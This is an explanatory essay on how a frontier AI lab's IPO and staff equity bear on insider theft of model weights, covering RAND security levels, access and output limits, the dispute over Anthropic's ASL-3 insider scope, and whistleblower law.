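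Anthropic's reason had to do with how openly it shares information internally. *Anthropic被曝9月上市，还要限制员工出售股票* (茄子, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei gives staff two long talks a month and sometimes posts blunt opinions on Slack. If thousands of employees hear things that could move the share price, any of them might trade on it or be accused of doing so. With a preset plan, employees decide to sell before they hear the news.

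A company could avoid the same problem by sharing information with fewer people. The choice between the two solutions might matter little to lawyers, but it matters for security, because a preset plan lets the company keep sharing information widely, and information that thousands of people know is easier to leak. Amodei said in 2023 that his approach was to protect a few pieces of information that really need it and to be as open as possible with the rest. Under that approach, the weights should be safe if they are among the protected information, but product plans and research results may not be.

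Preset plans would also slow down someone who wants to sell everything and leave. Under changes to Rule 10b5-1 that the SEC adopted in 2022, ordinary employees must wait 30 days after adopting a plan before their first sale under it, and executives must wait at least 90. Changing the amount, price or timing normally restarts the wait. An engineer who decided to join a rival couldn't use a new plan to sell that week.

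But someone who plans a theft well ahead can schedule the sales well ahead too. Depending on its terms, the plan may also keep selling after an employee resigns, in which case it gives them no reason to stay. The plan affects the risk of leaks mainly by spreading out the sales. An employee who sells a twentieth of their shares each month gradually exchanges their financial stake for cash, rather than doing so in a single day.

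### Trading and betting on inside information

Before a lab's IPO, an engineer who knows the next model is late has few ways to profit from that knowledge. After the IPO, the engineer can sell shares before the news comes out, tip off a friend, or trade options, which can multiply the gain from a small price change. US law forbids trading on important information that the public doesn't have, with prison sentences of up to 20 years and civil penalties of up to three times the profit. It can also punish someone who gives a tip but never trades.

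Staff at AI labs also know things that affect other companies' shares. They may know which chip maker is about to win a huge order, or which software company sells a product that the next model can replace. In *SEC v. Panuwat*, a drug company employee learned that his employer was about to be bought and purchased options in a similar company, whose shares then rose. A trading window at his own company would not have prevented the purchase, but a San Francisco jury found him liable for insider trading in 2024.

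Employees can also profit from confidential information without owning shares, by betting on prediction markets such as Polymarket and Kalshi. These markets take bets on events, including the dates when labs release new models. WIRED reported that OpenAI dismissed an employee in February 2026 for using confidential company information in connection with bets on prediction markets. According to the same article, the data company Unusual Whales found that 13 new accounts had bet about $300,000 on the right outcome in the 40 hours before OpenAI launched its web browser. The analysis did not establish who owned the accounts.

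OpenAI was private throughout, so insiders can profit this way without an IPO. The amounts are small next to what a state might pay for weights, but the bets are much easier to make. The bets can also reveal information. If several new accounts bet heavily on a launch next Tuesday, competitors can see the odds move.

More worryingly, an employee could profit from the damage a leak does. The hypothetical engineer with $10 million of shares would lose $1 million if a public leak lowered the price by 10% and nobody identified the culprit. After a listing, the engineer could first bet against the company, for example by selling borrowed shares and buying them back later at the lower price. A $15 million bet of that kind, made through a relative's account, would bring in $1.5 million, so the price fall that was supposed to deter the engineer would leave them $500,000 better off.

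Many listed companies prohibit staff from making such bets or from hedging, which means using options or similar contracts to protect themselves against a fall in the share price. Lock-up agreements usually forbid hedging too, but they expire. US rules require companies to disclose their hedging policies but not to ban hedging. A separate law bars directors, senior officers and large shareholders from selling the company's stock short. A lab that relies on staff shareholdings to deter leaks should ban hedging for everyone and keep the ban after the lock-up ends.

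A company can check the brokerage accounts that staff declare, but not a cousin's account or an anonymous cryptocurrency wallet. Market regulators, however, routinely look for unusual trades before big news and can demand the names behind them, so someone who bets against the company before leaking its model leaves a record that an ordinary leaker would not. To profit this way, the leaker also needs the leak to become public. Such bets are therefore probably a smaller danger than a private sale to one buyer, which trading rules do nothing to prevent.

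### Whether inventors leave after an IPO

The best-known study of departures after an IPO is Shai Bernstein's *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?* (2015). Bernstein used patent records, which name both the inventor and the company, to follow inventors at American companies that had filed to go public between 1985 and 2003.

Companies that go public differ from those that never try, so Bernstein compared companies that completed an IPO with others that filed for one and then withdrew. That comparison could still mislead, since a company might withdraw because its best people were already leaving. He therefore used changes in the Nasdaq stock index in the weeks after each filing, because a fall in the index made companies more likely to withdraw for reasons that had little to do with their own inventors.

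Bernstein found that going public led skilled inventors to leave, and that the patents of those who stayed received fewer citations. The listed companies also hired new inventors and bought outside technology. So an IPO seems to change who works at a company.

Cash may explain only part of this. Bernstein also considered whether managers of newly listed companies turn away from risky research because investors now watch them closely. Some inventors might leave for that reason even if they had nothing to sell. Inventors also disappear from patent records when they stop filing, so one who retired on IPO proceeds would not be counted as having moved.

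The result may not carry over well to AI labs, which publish or keep secret much of what other industries would patent. Their staff have also been selling shares for years through tender offers, so the IPO changes less for them than it did for an engineer in 1995 who had never been able to sell. Anthropic's staff have unvested units worth an average of $16 million per person at the IPO price, which is a strong reason to stay. But recent hires probably hold most of those units, while the people most able to retire are early employees who know the most.

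IPO money could also add a motive for theft, because it can pay for a startup. Some of the thieves in CERT's cases wanted material for a business of their own. An engineer might want the same, and one with $20 million wouldn't need to persuade an investor first.

### One release date or many

Field and Hanka (2001), in *The Expiration of IPO Share Lockups*, studied 1,948 share lock-ups at American companies and found that most lasted about 180 days. When the lock-ups expired, average trading volume rose permanently by about 40%, and the share price fell 1.5% over three days after adjusting for market movements. Both effects were much larger at companies backed by venture capital, and venture capitalists sold more aggressively than executives and other shareholders.

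The fall in price is strange because the expiry date is public and investors could sell in advance. Field and Hanka thought this might be partly because insiders sold more than the market had expected. The finding about venture capitalists suggests that a company worried about its price should be more concerned about its investors selling than its engineers. Releasing a small number of staff shares early, as Anthropic did, should do little harm to the price.

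Several small releases let the market absorb the shares gradually and show investors each time how eager insiders are to sell, but they also prolong the uncertainty. MarketWatch's Michael Kramer argued that Anthropic's schedule could weigh on the price for most of a year, because each results announcement brings more shares to the market. The stock was at $88.30 when his article appeared, and two weeks later it had risen by more than a third. None of the releases had happened yet, so the rise doesn't show he was wrong about them, but factors other than supply clearly affect the price too.

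An employee who sells all their shares ends up with the same expected loss from leaking under either schedule. If the hypothetical engineer sells all $6 million of vested shares, that loss falls by $600,000, or by $3.3 million if the company had the right to take back shares but not the cash from selling them. It falls all at once with a single release date, and with ten equal releases it falls in steps of $60,000 or $330,000, none of which is likely to change anyone's mind about stealing a model.

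Departures are a better reason to prefer several dates. Suppose 20 of a lab's 2,000 staff leave in a normal month. If a single release prompts another 200 to resign within a month, the security team has to review 220 departing employees instead of the usual 20. If ten monthly releases each prompt 20 extra resignations, the team has to review 40 a month, which it can plan for. These numbers are invented, and the real increase might be far smaller, but a security team is more likely to miss someone copying files when many people resign at once.

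A company whose lock-up ends on a single date can prepare by bringing in extra reviewers for a few weeks. But Anthropic's schedule has 23 releases, about 16 days apart on average, so applying CERT's 30-day period of closer monitoring around each one would mean monitoring everyone more closely all year. The security team would do better to improve its ordinary monitoring, ignore most of the release dates, and keep the extra reviewers for May, when the last staff shares are released.

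Staggered dates can also fall close together by accident. If a lock-up release, a vesting date and the opening of a trading window all fall in the same week, staff have good reason to wait for that week and then leave together. The finance team usually sets the lock-up release with the banks, the pay team sets the vesting dates, and the lawyers set the trading window. A lab can avoid the overlap by moving vesting dates a few weeks away from the others, which is easy to do before it makes the grants.

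Lengthening the lock-up to improve security would do more harm than good. It would annoy everyone who has earned their shares and push some of them toward private deals that the company can't see, and it wouldn't stop anyone from leaving. A company that wants staff to have more at stake can grant new shares that vest over the following years, although that is expensive.

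## Limiting and watching access to the weights

Engineers may not care about losing shares if they want everyone to have a model or if a foreign state has threatened their parents. Limits on who can access the weights and how quickly data can leave the servers help prevent leaks by these engineers as well as by people who want money. The limits can also protect copies held by cloud companies and other partners, whose staff may own none of the developer's stock.

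### Fewer people, and never one acting alone

A company normally starts by cutting the number of people with access, because every later control is easier when it covers fewer people. Many researchers, for example, can work through software that runs the model without exposing the file. In 2024, RAND suggested that at most 100 people should be able to run their own code on the weights through a restricted connection, at most 50 should work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and at most 20 should be able to make copies. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees when it listed, so 100 people would be about 2% of its staff.

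RAND's experts disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted that the weights could not be secure unless the number fell to roughly the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary, unworkable or unjustified.

Access should also expire. Anthropic (2026) describes one way to do this in a plan from October 2024, which it called non-binding and still keeps on its policy page. An employee who needed the weights would have to use a physical security key, give a reason and get a colleague's approval, and would then have only temporary access.

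Suppose, for illustration, that 200 people at a lab can copy the weights, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance in any year of deciding to leak them. The chance that at least one does is about 2% a year. Cutting the number of people with access to 20 lowers it to 0.2%. If copying also needs approval from another of the 20, and approvers always check properly, a leak requires two people who both want it, and the chance falls to about 2 in a million a year.

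But if colleagues approve one request in ten without reading it, the chance is about 2 in 10,000, a hundred times higher. Unread approvals are therefore a bigger risk than collusion, at least if people decide independently whether to leak, though close friends on the same team might not.

### Guarded servers and a slow way out

RAND advises keeping weights off laptops and storing them in a few centrally managed places, on machines used for nothing else, behind at least two locked doors or guard posts. Researchers would send their work to the server and get results back. This can require rebuilding a lot of software, because many popular tools for debugging models and studying their inner workings give the user the full weights.

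RAND's experts agreed overwhelmingly that companies should move to confidential computing, in which a protected part of the chip decrypts the weights and nothing outside it can read them. In 2024 the technology was not yet ready for everyday use on AI chips.

The next step is to limit how fast data can leave, which helps because the weights are so large. At 1 megabyte per second, copying out a 2-terabyte model takes about 23 days. The table compares this with an ordinary fast connection and with two limits that RAND gives as examples.

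| Limit on outgoing data | Time for 2 terabytes to leave |
|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 4.4 hours |
| 1 megabyte per second | 23 days |
| 1 gigabyte per month (one researcher's quota) | 167 years |
| 400 kilobytes per hour (one server) | 571 years |

Someone could copy the model overnight at gigabit speed, but at 1 megabyte per second the transfer would take more than three weeks. A security team that checks traffic daily would then have about 23 chances to notice it, though a team that checks once a quarter might still miss it.

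The 23-day estimate is too long, because part of a model, or a compressed copy like the one that leaked from Mistral's customer, may still be useful. RAND therefore advises companies to assume that the useful size is at most a tenth of the full size. On that assumption, the security team has only about two days at 1 megabyte per second.

RAND's examples are also not quite consistent. It suggests keeping total output below 1% of the model's size per year, which is 20 gigabytes for a 2-terabyte model. But it also suggests giving up to 50 accounts a monthly quota, and 50 researchers who each used a full gigabyte a month would take out 600 gigabytes a year. A company that adopted the quotas would also need an overall cap.

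The experts disagreed about these limits too. Some thought them extremely useful and barely disruptive to legitimate work, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive. The limits do little to protect secrets that fit in smaller files. The 2,000 pages Ding took from Google would probably fit within any limit loose enough for normal office work.

### Logs, vetting and departures

Logs let a company work out who opened what, if staff cannot edit the logs and someone reads them. RAND recommends automatic alerts for unusual traffic as well as regular checks by people. Anthropic also planned to store fake weights that nobody has a reason to open, so that any access to them would set off an alarm. RAND recommends such traps too, but notes that many experts think they don't work.

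RAND also wants companies to tell staff that they monitor access to the weights. This costs almost nothing and may deter people who would otherwise underestimate their chance of getting caught.

Vetting comes later because it is slower, more intrusive and less reliable. RAND recommends background checks for all employees and extensive screening every six months for those with access to the weights. Government security clearance investigators look for heavy debts and unexplained wealth. Neither sign is much use at a lab where an engineer can make $8 million in a single tender offer, because few of these employees have heavy debts and their wealth has a known source.

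Vetting during hiring also can't detect someone whom a foreign state recruits later. RAND warns that recruiters often pretend to be someone else and choose a story that matches the employee's beliefs, so the employee may not know whom they are helping. Colleagues may have a better chance of noticing a change. RAND cites a US Defense Department report which found that in almost 40% of cases where an employee was convicted of taking information, people had noticed worrying behavior before the arrest.

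A lab has good reason to end an employee's access to the weights on the day they give notice, collect their devices and review their logs, because CERT found that many thefts happen within 30 days of leaving. The review should go back at least a year, because Ding's main uploads had ended about eight months before he left Google.

Access that expires by default makes it much easier to remove access when people resign, since many of them will have none left. It also covers people who change teams, whom a resignation check would miss. If the company removes access for everyone who leaves, nobody needs to take it as an accusation. But if it escorts people out of the building as soon as they resign, others will stop giving notice.

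### RAND's five security levels

RAND groups these and many other measures into five levels, according to how capable an attacker they could probably stop.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | What it asks about insiders |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Limit access by role; otherwise trust staff to keep sensitive data on company systems |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | Keep weights off laptops and log access; insider threats are out of scope |
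| SL3 | Criminal groups, industrial spies and insiders | Cap access, require a second approval, limit output and screen staff |
| SL4 | Most operations by leading state hacking groups | Enforce output limits in hardware, delay code changes for review and test staff integrity |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Isolate the weights from outside networks and supervise everyone who gets near them |

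A company can therefore do everything RAND lists for SL2 and still have no real defense against its own engineers. RAND calls insiders one of the biggest risks for a company at that level.

SL3 is the first level designed to stop insiders, but RAND assumes those insiders have far fewer resources than a professional hacking team. An engineer acting for a foreign state could have the state's money and skills, so stopping that engineer might take SL4 or SL5. At SL4, RAND suggests a program like the one the US military uses to judge who is reliable enough to work with nuclear weapons. It also calls for guards and electronic systems to ensure that even two people acting together can't reach the machines without further approval.

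Higher security levels (SLs) need more independent layers of defense, each of which should hold even if all the others fail. RAND asks for two at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. It wrote in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably need help from national security agencies.

RAND offered the levels as a guide, not a pass-or-fail standard. Its experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the highest levels. Some thought SL3 would stop anyone, while others thought nothing would seriously hinder the best state hackers. Only two of the 32 people RAND interviewed specialized in insider threats, so its advice about staff may be weaker than its advice about hackers.

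### Ideas that people carry in their heads

These measures don't stop an engineer from describing a training method to someone outside the lab. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's levels to cover such knowledge. According to the paper, better methods have roughly tripled each year what developers can get from the same amount of computing. A thief with enough chips and staff can use a stolen method in every later model, whereas stolen weights provide one model that can be used straight away.

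The RAND team asked 20 experts to rate 44 ways of stealing this kind of knowledge. The experts were most concerned about human contact, including employees who accidentally reveal something in conversation or at a conference. They thought even amateurs could exploit some weaknesses, such as careless former employees.

The main defense is compartmentalization, or dividing the work so that few people know all of it. At the second level, teams share sensitive research only with those who need it, and departing staff go through a set exit procedure. The third level adds formal compartments with code names, separate confidentiality agreements, screening of new hires and software that monitors for unusual behavior.

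At the fourth level, staff would face strict rules on foreign travel, have to report certain relationships and be screened when leaving secure rooms. They would also have to take vacations, so that colleagues doing their work in the meantime might notice anything they had been hiding. At the fifth level, nobody could work on the most sensitive ideas from home or belong to more than one of the top compartments, and some staff might live on site.

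AI tools make compartments harder to maintain. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warned that an internal coding assistant with access to the whole codebase might reveal restricted work to unauthorized employees. Labs now use AI for most of their code, so limiting what employees can open protects little unless their assistants have the same limits.

A company doesn't need the same level for everything. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a lab that aims to protect its weights at the fourth level and its ideas at the second. That seems sensible for most labs, because researchers need to talk to each other far more than they need to read the weights file.

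### What five companies say they do

Anthropic has published the most about its controls. In May 2025 it began applying its ASL-3 standard, a set of safeguards for models that might help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic said it was using more than 100 security controls, including requiring two people to approve access to weights and "preliminary" limits on outgoing data. In a longer report, it said its first attempt would "almost certainly not be perfect".

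Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 and explained that some of the stronger safeguards would be difficult or impossible for a company to achieve alone (Anthropic, 2026). In the July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic promises to keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3. It recommends security at about SL4 for the whole industry but says it cannot commit to following that recommendation by itself. The blogger thezvi objected in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the rewrite broke promises people had relied on when making important decisions.

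Anthropic also plans to collect logs of all its critical AI development work and have AI search them for threats, including worrying behavior by staff. It describes the goals in its safety roadmap as public targets rather than "hard commitments".

OpenAI tightened its security in 2025. That July, the Financial Times reported that staff could discuss some projects only with colleagues cleared for them, that the company kept some technology on offline computers, and that it blocked unapproved internet connections. OpenAI has since said it uses access controls, limits on outgoing data, monitoring and an insider-risk program.

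In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind used RAND's scale to recommend about SL2 for models that could greatly help with cyberattacks, rising to SL4 for models that could automate AI research. Like Anthropic, it argued that one company's security does much less good if others don't match it.

Meta has published the weights of many of its models, so those don't need guarding. In its 2025 framework, Meta promised that if a model reached the highest risk level, it would limit access to a small number of experts and protect the model against theft as far as was technically feasible and commercially practicable. xAI said in August 2025 that its security could stop a motivated thief without state backing. That same month, it sued Xuechen Li for allegedly copying confidential files.

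| Company | What it has said | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Will keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | Its own account of its controls |
| OpenAI | Uses access limits, outgoing-data limits and an insider-risk program | Found a hidden recorder within days, if prosecutors have the date right |
| Google DeepMind | Recommends SL2 to SL4, depending on the model | Google missed most of Ding's uploads until after he resigned |
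| Meta | Will restrict access to its riskiest models | LLaMA leaked in 2023, probably through an outside recipient |
| xAI | Can stop a motivated thief without state backing | Says a log review caught Li's alleged copying, after the fact |

The last column contains little evidence because none of the five appears to have published an independent test of whether its limits on staff work. The incidents are weak evidence because they involved documents, recordings or an older model that Meta had shared widely. Google may also have fixed the gap that allowed Ding's uploads in 2022. Companies have a fair reason for saying little, since a detailed audit would also help a thief, but they could let an outside expert examine the controls in private and publish only the conclusion.

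### Whether Anthropic met its own standard

The most detailed public argument about a lab's security is about who counts as an insider. In its May 2025 policy, Anthropic promised that ASL-3 would protect the weights against most attackers, including criminal groups, corporate espionage teams and its own employees. A footnote excluded "sophisticated" insiders, defined as people who have permanent access to the systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. The promise still covered "basic" insiders, who don't have such access.

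The terms "basic" and "sophisticated" insider are misleading because they refer to access, not skill. Even a new engineer counts as sophisticated if they can request an hour on the right server, whereas a skilled hacker in the sales department is a basic insider. The standard therefore doesn't cover the people best placed to leak the weights. Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders on May 14, shortly before it put ASL-3 into effect. Until then it had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders".

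People who are out of scope still face controls. Two-person approval and limits on outgoing data apply mainly to people with access to the weights, and Anthropic promised to strengthen its protections against them, but it did not claim that these controls were enough.

Habryka (2025), in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, argued that the company was probably breaking even this narrower promise, which included protection against corporate espionage teams. Anthropic's models run in data centers owned by Amazon, Google and Microsoft. He reasoned that an espionage team at one of those companies, with a senior executive's support, could get physical access to the machines and extract the weights.

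Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applied ASL-3 in all its cloud environments and had made no exceptions. Holden Karnofsky, also of Anthropic, said that Habryka's scenario was out of scope because insiders can include people at partner companies. He cited a definition from the US cybersecurity agency CISA that seemed to support this. He also doubted that cloud companies have teams whose job is to steal from partners, or that their executives would approve such theft.

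Habryka answered that nobody he had asked outside Anthropic read "insiders" that way. He estimated that Karnofsky's definition would cover 2,000 to 3,000 people, while readers would expect 50 to 100. Karnofsky doubted that thousands of people at partners had authorized access. Habryka put the chance of one of the three companies attempting such a theft within a year at only about 6%.

Karnofsky then said he had used "sophisticated insiders" to mean people with authorized access to the weights, and that he was not sure why the policy was worded differently. Habryka replied that his complaint then applied again, because most data center managers lack that authorization and so would not be exempt. The exchange ended without agreement.

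Habryka's argument about the wording is stronger. A reader who sees "internal employees" in a list of attackers will not guess that "insiders" in the footnote includes another company's managers. But neither side published evidence that would settle whether anyone at those companies could take the weights. Clinton said he couldn't discuss specific partnerships.

Both sides accept that Anthropic's standard did not cover its own employees with authorized access to the weights, which matters more for leaks by staff than the part they dispute. Anthropic's later promise to keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 does not by itself change that. Its recommendations for the industry go much further. Once AI can automate AI research, Anthropic wants developers to show that even malicious insiders with the highest access, including the chief executive, could not do much to raise the risk of a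 catastrophe.

### Security duties in law

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework explaining how they secure unreleased weights against unauthorized transfer by people inside or outside the company. The developer chooses the measures, then has to follow them. Each violation of its framework can cost the developer up to $1 million, which is less than the average OpenAI employee received in stock in 2025. The law also requires developers to report certain incidents to the state, but a theft of weights counts only if it leads to death or injury.

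The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, goes into more detail about staff. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter must state which attackers they aim to stop, including insiders. They also agree to run background checks on people who could reach unreleased weights, and to report a serious security breach within five days. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only this chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Meta must still comply with the EU AI Act, which requires providers of the most capable models to have adequate cybersecurity.

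OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is both its framework under California's SB 53 and its public summary under the EU code. Anthropic says it handles SB 53 in documents separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, so breaking a promise in that policy may not violate SB 53 unless the promise also appears in Anthropic's SB 53 framework.

The EU code also makes it harder to leave out the staff closest to the weights, because it doesn't exempt insiders who have access. But neither set of rules requires a particular RAND level, and a regulator checking compliance would depend heavily on what the company chose to show.

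### What the controls cost

The most obvious drawback of access controls is waiting. If 300 researchers at the invented lab each lose 20 minutes a day to approvals and restricted tools, the lab loses 100 hours a day, or the work of about 12.5 people. At $1.5 million of stock pay each, that is roughly $19 million a year, which a frontier lab can easily afford. Delaying the next model would cost far more, and a lab that believes its rivals are a few months behind may refuse controls that slow its research by even a few weeks.

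These controls burden some staff more than others. Someone who tests how a model answers questions may never notice a limit on outgoing data, while someone who studies the weights themselves might have to work in a sealed room. Many of the people who study weights are safety researchers, so a badly designed control could slow safety work more than product development. RAND suggested monthly quotas partly to keep flexible research possible.

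Monitoring can also make staff feel distrusted. People who expect AI to read their messages may stop asking awkward questions or sharing half-formed ideas, and some will leave for a lab with fewer rules. Labs can limit this by monitoring their systems more closely than their staff. Checking every transfer out of a weights server is less intrusive than scoring each employee's mood, and more likely to catch a theft.

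Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found that their experts mostly agreed that strong security was necessary and expensive, but disagreed about whether the benefit justified the cost. The early controls are the easiest to justify because expiring access, second approvals and a limit on outgoing data affect perhaps a hundred people, while travel rules and relationship reports could intrude on the private lives of everyone who knows something valuable.

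### Restricting access by nationality

In June 2026 a US government order barred foreign nationals, including those on Anthropic's staff, from accessing two of the company's models. Unlike RAND's controls, which base access on what a person's job requires, the order based it on citizenship. An engineer could therefore lose access without having done anything suspicious, even if their work depended on it. The order was also broader than a limit on the weights file because it covered access to the models themselves.

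A serious argument for considering foreign ties is that a government can threaten relatives who live under its control. RAND cites reports of China pressuring people abroad on a large scale. But citizenship is a crude measure of that risk, because a US citizen may have parents in China and a Canadian engineer may have no connection to any hostile state. Two of the insiders RAND uses as examples, Ana Montes and Robert Hanssen, were American officials who spied for Cuba and Russia.

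Such rules can also drive away people a lab needs. The US Justice Department's China Initiative, which ran from 2018 to 2022, was meant to stop economic espionage, but several cases against academics collapsed. For *Caught in the Crossfire* (2023), Xie and colleagues surveyed about 1,300 researchers of Chinese descent at American universities and found that 72% did not feel safe as academic researchers. Scientists who leave the country for that reason can legally take years of knowledge with them.

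US law bars employers from discriminating by national origin, and often by citizenship status, unless a law or government order requires it. A lab that decides on its own to keep foreign engineers away from its models therefore takes a greater legal risk than one following an order. In 2023 the Justice Department sued SpaceX, alleging that it had turned away refugees and people granted asylum. SpaceX had cited export rules to defend its hiring practices. The department dropped the case in 2025.

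A lab can address foreign pressure on its staff without treating them differently by nationality. It can screen everyone with the same access in the same way, ask all of them about relatives or business interests that someone could use against them, and offer help to anyone who reports a threat. An engineer who expects to lose access because of where their parents live has a strong reason not to report a threat.

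## Keeping lawful disclosure open

Share terms that make it expensive for staff to steal weights can also make it expensive to warn someone about a dangerous model. An engineer who finds that a model could help someone build a biological weapon may need to show confidential test results to people outside the team. The broad forfeiture clause in the earlier example would penalize this disclosure too, and it added more to the expected cost of sharing a safety document than to the expected cost of stealing weights.

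A lab that discourages lawful reports may also have more leaks. An employee who expects a manager to suppress a concern, and believes they would lose their shares for calling a regulator, may talk to a reporter anonymously instead.

### Separating a report from a leak

A drafter can separate reports from leaks by what the employee disclosed and to whom. An investigator assessing whether a model is dangerous needs test results, emails about the decision to release it and perhaps supervised use of it, but not a copy of the weights. A regulator that needs the weights can demand them from the company. The table shows one way to divide the cases.

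| What the employee shares | With a regulator, their own lawyer or an internal channel | With an outside evaluator the lab has appointed | With the press or public |
|---|---|---|---|
| A concern in their own words | No penalty | No penalty | No penalty unless it reveals secrets |
| Test results and internal documents | No penalty | No penalty within the agreed scope | Dismissal at most |
| Model weights | Only through the company | Only through the company | Loss of all shares |

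The invented lab could then add an exception to its narrow forfeiture clause:

> You will not lose shares, or the chance to sell them, for reporting a concern in good faith to a government body, your lawyer, the company's reporting channel or an evaluator the company has appointed. You may give them the documents they need to assess the concern. This does not allow you to copy or share model weights.

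The exception mentions selling shares because OpenAI could once exclude people from its tender offers. The phrase "good faith" protects people who turn out to be wrong.

The phrase "the documents they need" is the weak point, because an employee who downloads 2,000 pages to be safe will look a lot like Linwei Ding to a security team. The lab can reduce this problem by letting staff attach documents to a report inside its own systems, which preserves the evidence without anyone taking a copy home.

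### Whether stock options keep people quiet

The best evidence that equity discourages staff from reporting misconduct comes from research on accounting fraud. *Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting* (Call, Kedia and Rajgopal, 2016) examined companies that shareholders had sued over misleading accounts. The sample covered 784 class actions at 663 companies between 1996 and 2011, according to a summary by Posner (2016). The study compared the stock options these companies granted ordinary staff with grants at similar companies, and with the same companies' grants in other years.

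While they were misreporting, the companies granted ordinary staff options over an average of 2.49% of their shares, compared with 1.62% at the control companies. Grants were lower before the misreporting began (2.17%) and after it came to light (1.67%). Companies where no employee blew the whistle granted 2.44% during the misreporting, 78% more than the 1.37% granted where someone did. Their staff also held options over more of the company's shares in total (6.14% compared with 3.47%).

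The economists' explanation is that false accounts push up the share price, so staff with many options gain from the fraud and lose when someone exposes it. Call and colleagues also suggested that managers might grant the options for this reason. But they called their evidence "circumstantial" because they couldn't observe why any employee spoke up or stayed silent. The accounting professor Richard Sloan agreed in a published reply, *Discussion of: Rank and file employees*, in which he found the evidence intriguing but puzzling in several respects.

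Other explanations are possible. A company short of cash may pay its staff in options and also be more tempted to falsify its accounts. A company where staff trust their managers may settle complaints internally, and would then appear in the data as having no whistleblowers. *How Stock Options Influence Whistleblowing Intentions* also sets out an argument that equity should encourage executives to report fraud, because people paid in stock should want to stop it before it gets out of hand.

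The result may apply more strongly at AI labs, where staff hold far more equity. The options in Anthropic's prospectus come to about 13% of its existing shares, twice the average at the companies where nobody spoke up. Anthropic's figure, however, includes executives and probably some former staff. But a fraud report almost always lowers the share price, while a safety report might lead to a quiet fix that investors never hear about. Most of the cases also predate the SEC's current whistleblower reward program, which took effect in August 2011.

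If the explanation is right, equity can discourage a report even at a company that never retaliates. If the hypothetical engineer's report delays a launch and the shares fall 5%, the engineer loses $500,000 on a $10 million holding, which would not be reimbursed under any whistleblower law. Selling shares reduces that loss, so tender offers and early releases from a lock-up reduce the financial cost of reporting.

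### The right-to-warn letter and the complaint to the SEC

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, risked nearly $2 million of vested equity by refusing to sign the company's exit agreement, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026).

That June, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, several of them anonymously. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help them, because those laws cover illegal conduct and many of the risks that worried them were not yet illegal.

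The letter's signatories asked companies to make four promises. Companies would not use equity or anything else to stop people from criticizing them over risks. They would set up an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and a suitable independent organization. They would let staff discuss risks publicly as long as the staff protected trade secrets. The fourth promise, and the most contentious, was not to punish anyone who published confidential information about risks after every other route had failed. Even a sympathetic company would hesitate to agree to this, because the employee would decide when the other routes had failed. The signatories did not ask for a right to release weights.

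In July 2024, whistleblowers complained to the SEC that OpenAI's agreements broke SEC rules. They alleged that the company required staff to give up their right to whistleblower rewards and to get its consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities. OpenAI replied that its policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures. The exit release that Vox published did let staff give information to government agencies, so the complaint may have relied on other documents or earlier versions. The SEC does not appear to have brought a case.

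KKC, the law firm that represented the whistleblowers, wrote in *The Urgent Case for the AI Whistleblower Protections* that some of its clients had broken agreements without knowing they were illegal. No court has ruled on whether the agreements were illegal, but if the firm is right, other staff probably obeyed the same terms and said nothing.

### What the law protects

The complaint to the SEC relied on Rule 21F-17. Under that rule, nobody may "take any action to impede" a person from contacting the SEC's staff about a possible securities violation, and threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement counts as such an action (eCFR, *Staff communications with individuals reporting possible securities law violations*). The company can therefore break the rule through the wording of a contract, even if it never silences anyone. Sayidali and colleagues reported a record number of cases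 under the rule in the 2024 fiscal year, one of which ended in an $18 million penalty.

The rule can apply to private companies too. In 2023 Monolith Resources, a private energy company, paid $225,000 over exit agreements in which staff gave up the right to whistleblower rewards. A writer in the National Law Review questioned whether the SEC's authority extends to every "person", but a lab that sells shares to investors would have trouble arguing that it is exempt.

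The Defend Trade Secrets Act, which companies use to sue leakers, also protects some people who report those companies. According to govinfo's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, an employee or contractor may disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. They may also include it in a sealed court filing. Employers must mention this immunity in their confidentiality agreements, and can't recover extra damages or legal fees from an employee they didn't notify.

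However, this immunity covers liability under trade secret law and does not mention share agreements, so the company might still try to take someone's shares for breach of contract. It also does not excuse breaking into a system to get the evidence, and the employee may have to prove that it applies. In *Unum v. Loftus* (2016), an insurance company sued an employee who had taken boxes of documents. He said they were for his lawyer, but a federal judge in Massachusetts refused to dismiss the company's claim on that basis.

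SB 53, the California law that requires labs to publish their security measures, goes further because it protects reports of some dangers even when no one has broken a law. Under the text on FindLaw, a developer may not stop a "covered employee" from reporting a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or retaliate for such a report. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe the report, and can make it to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with authority to investigate.

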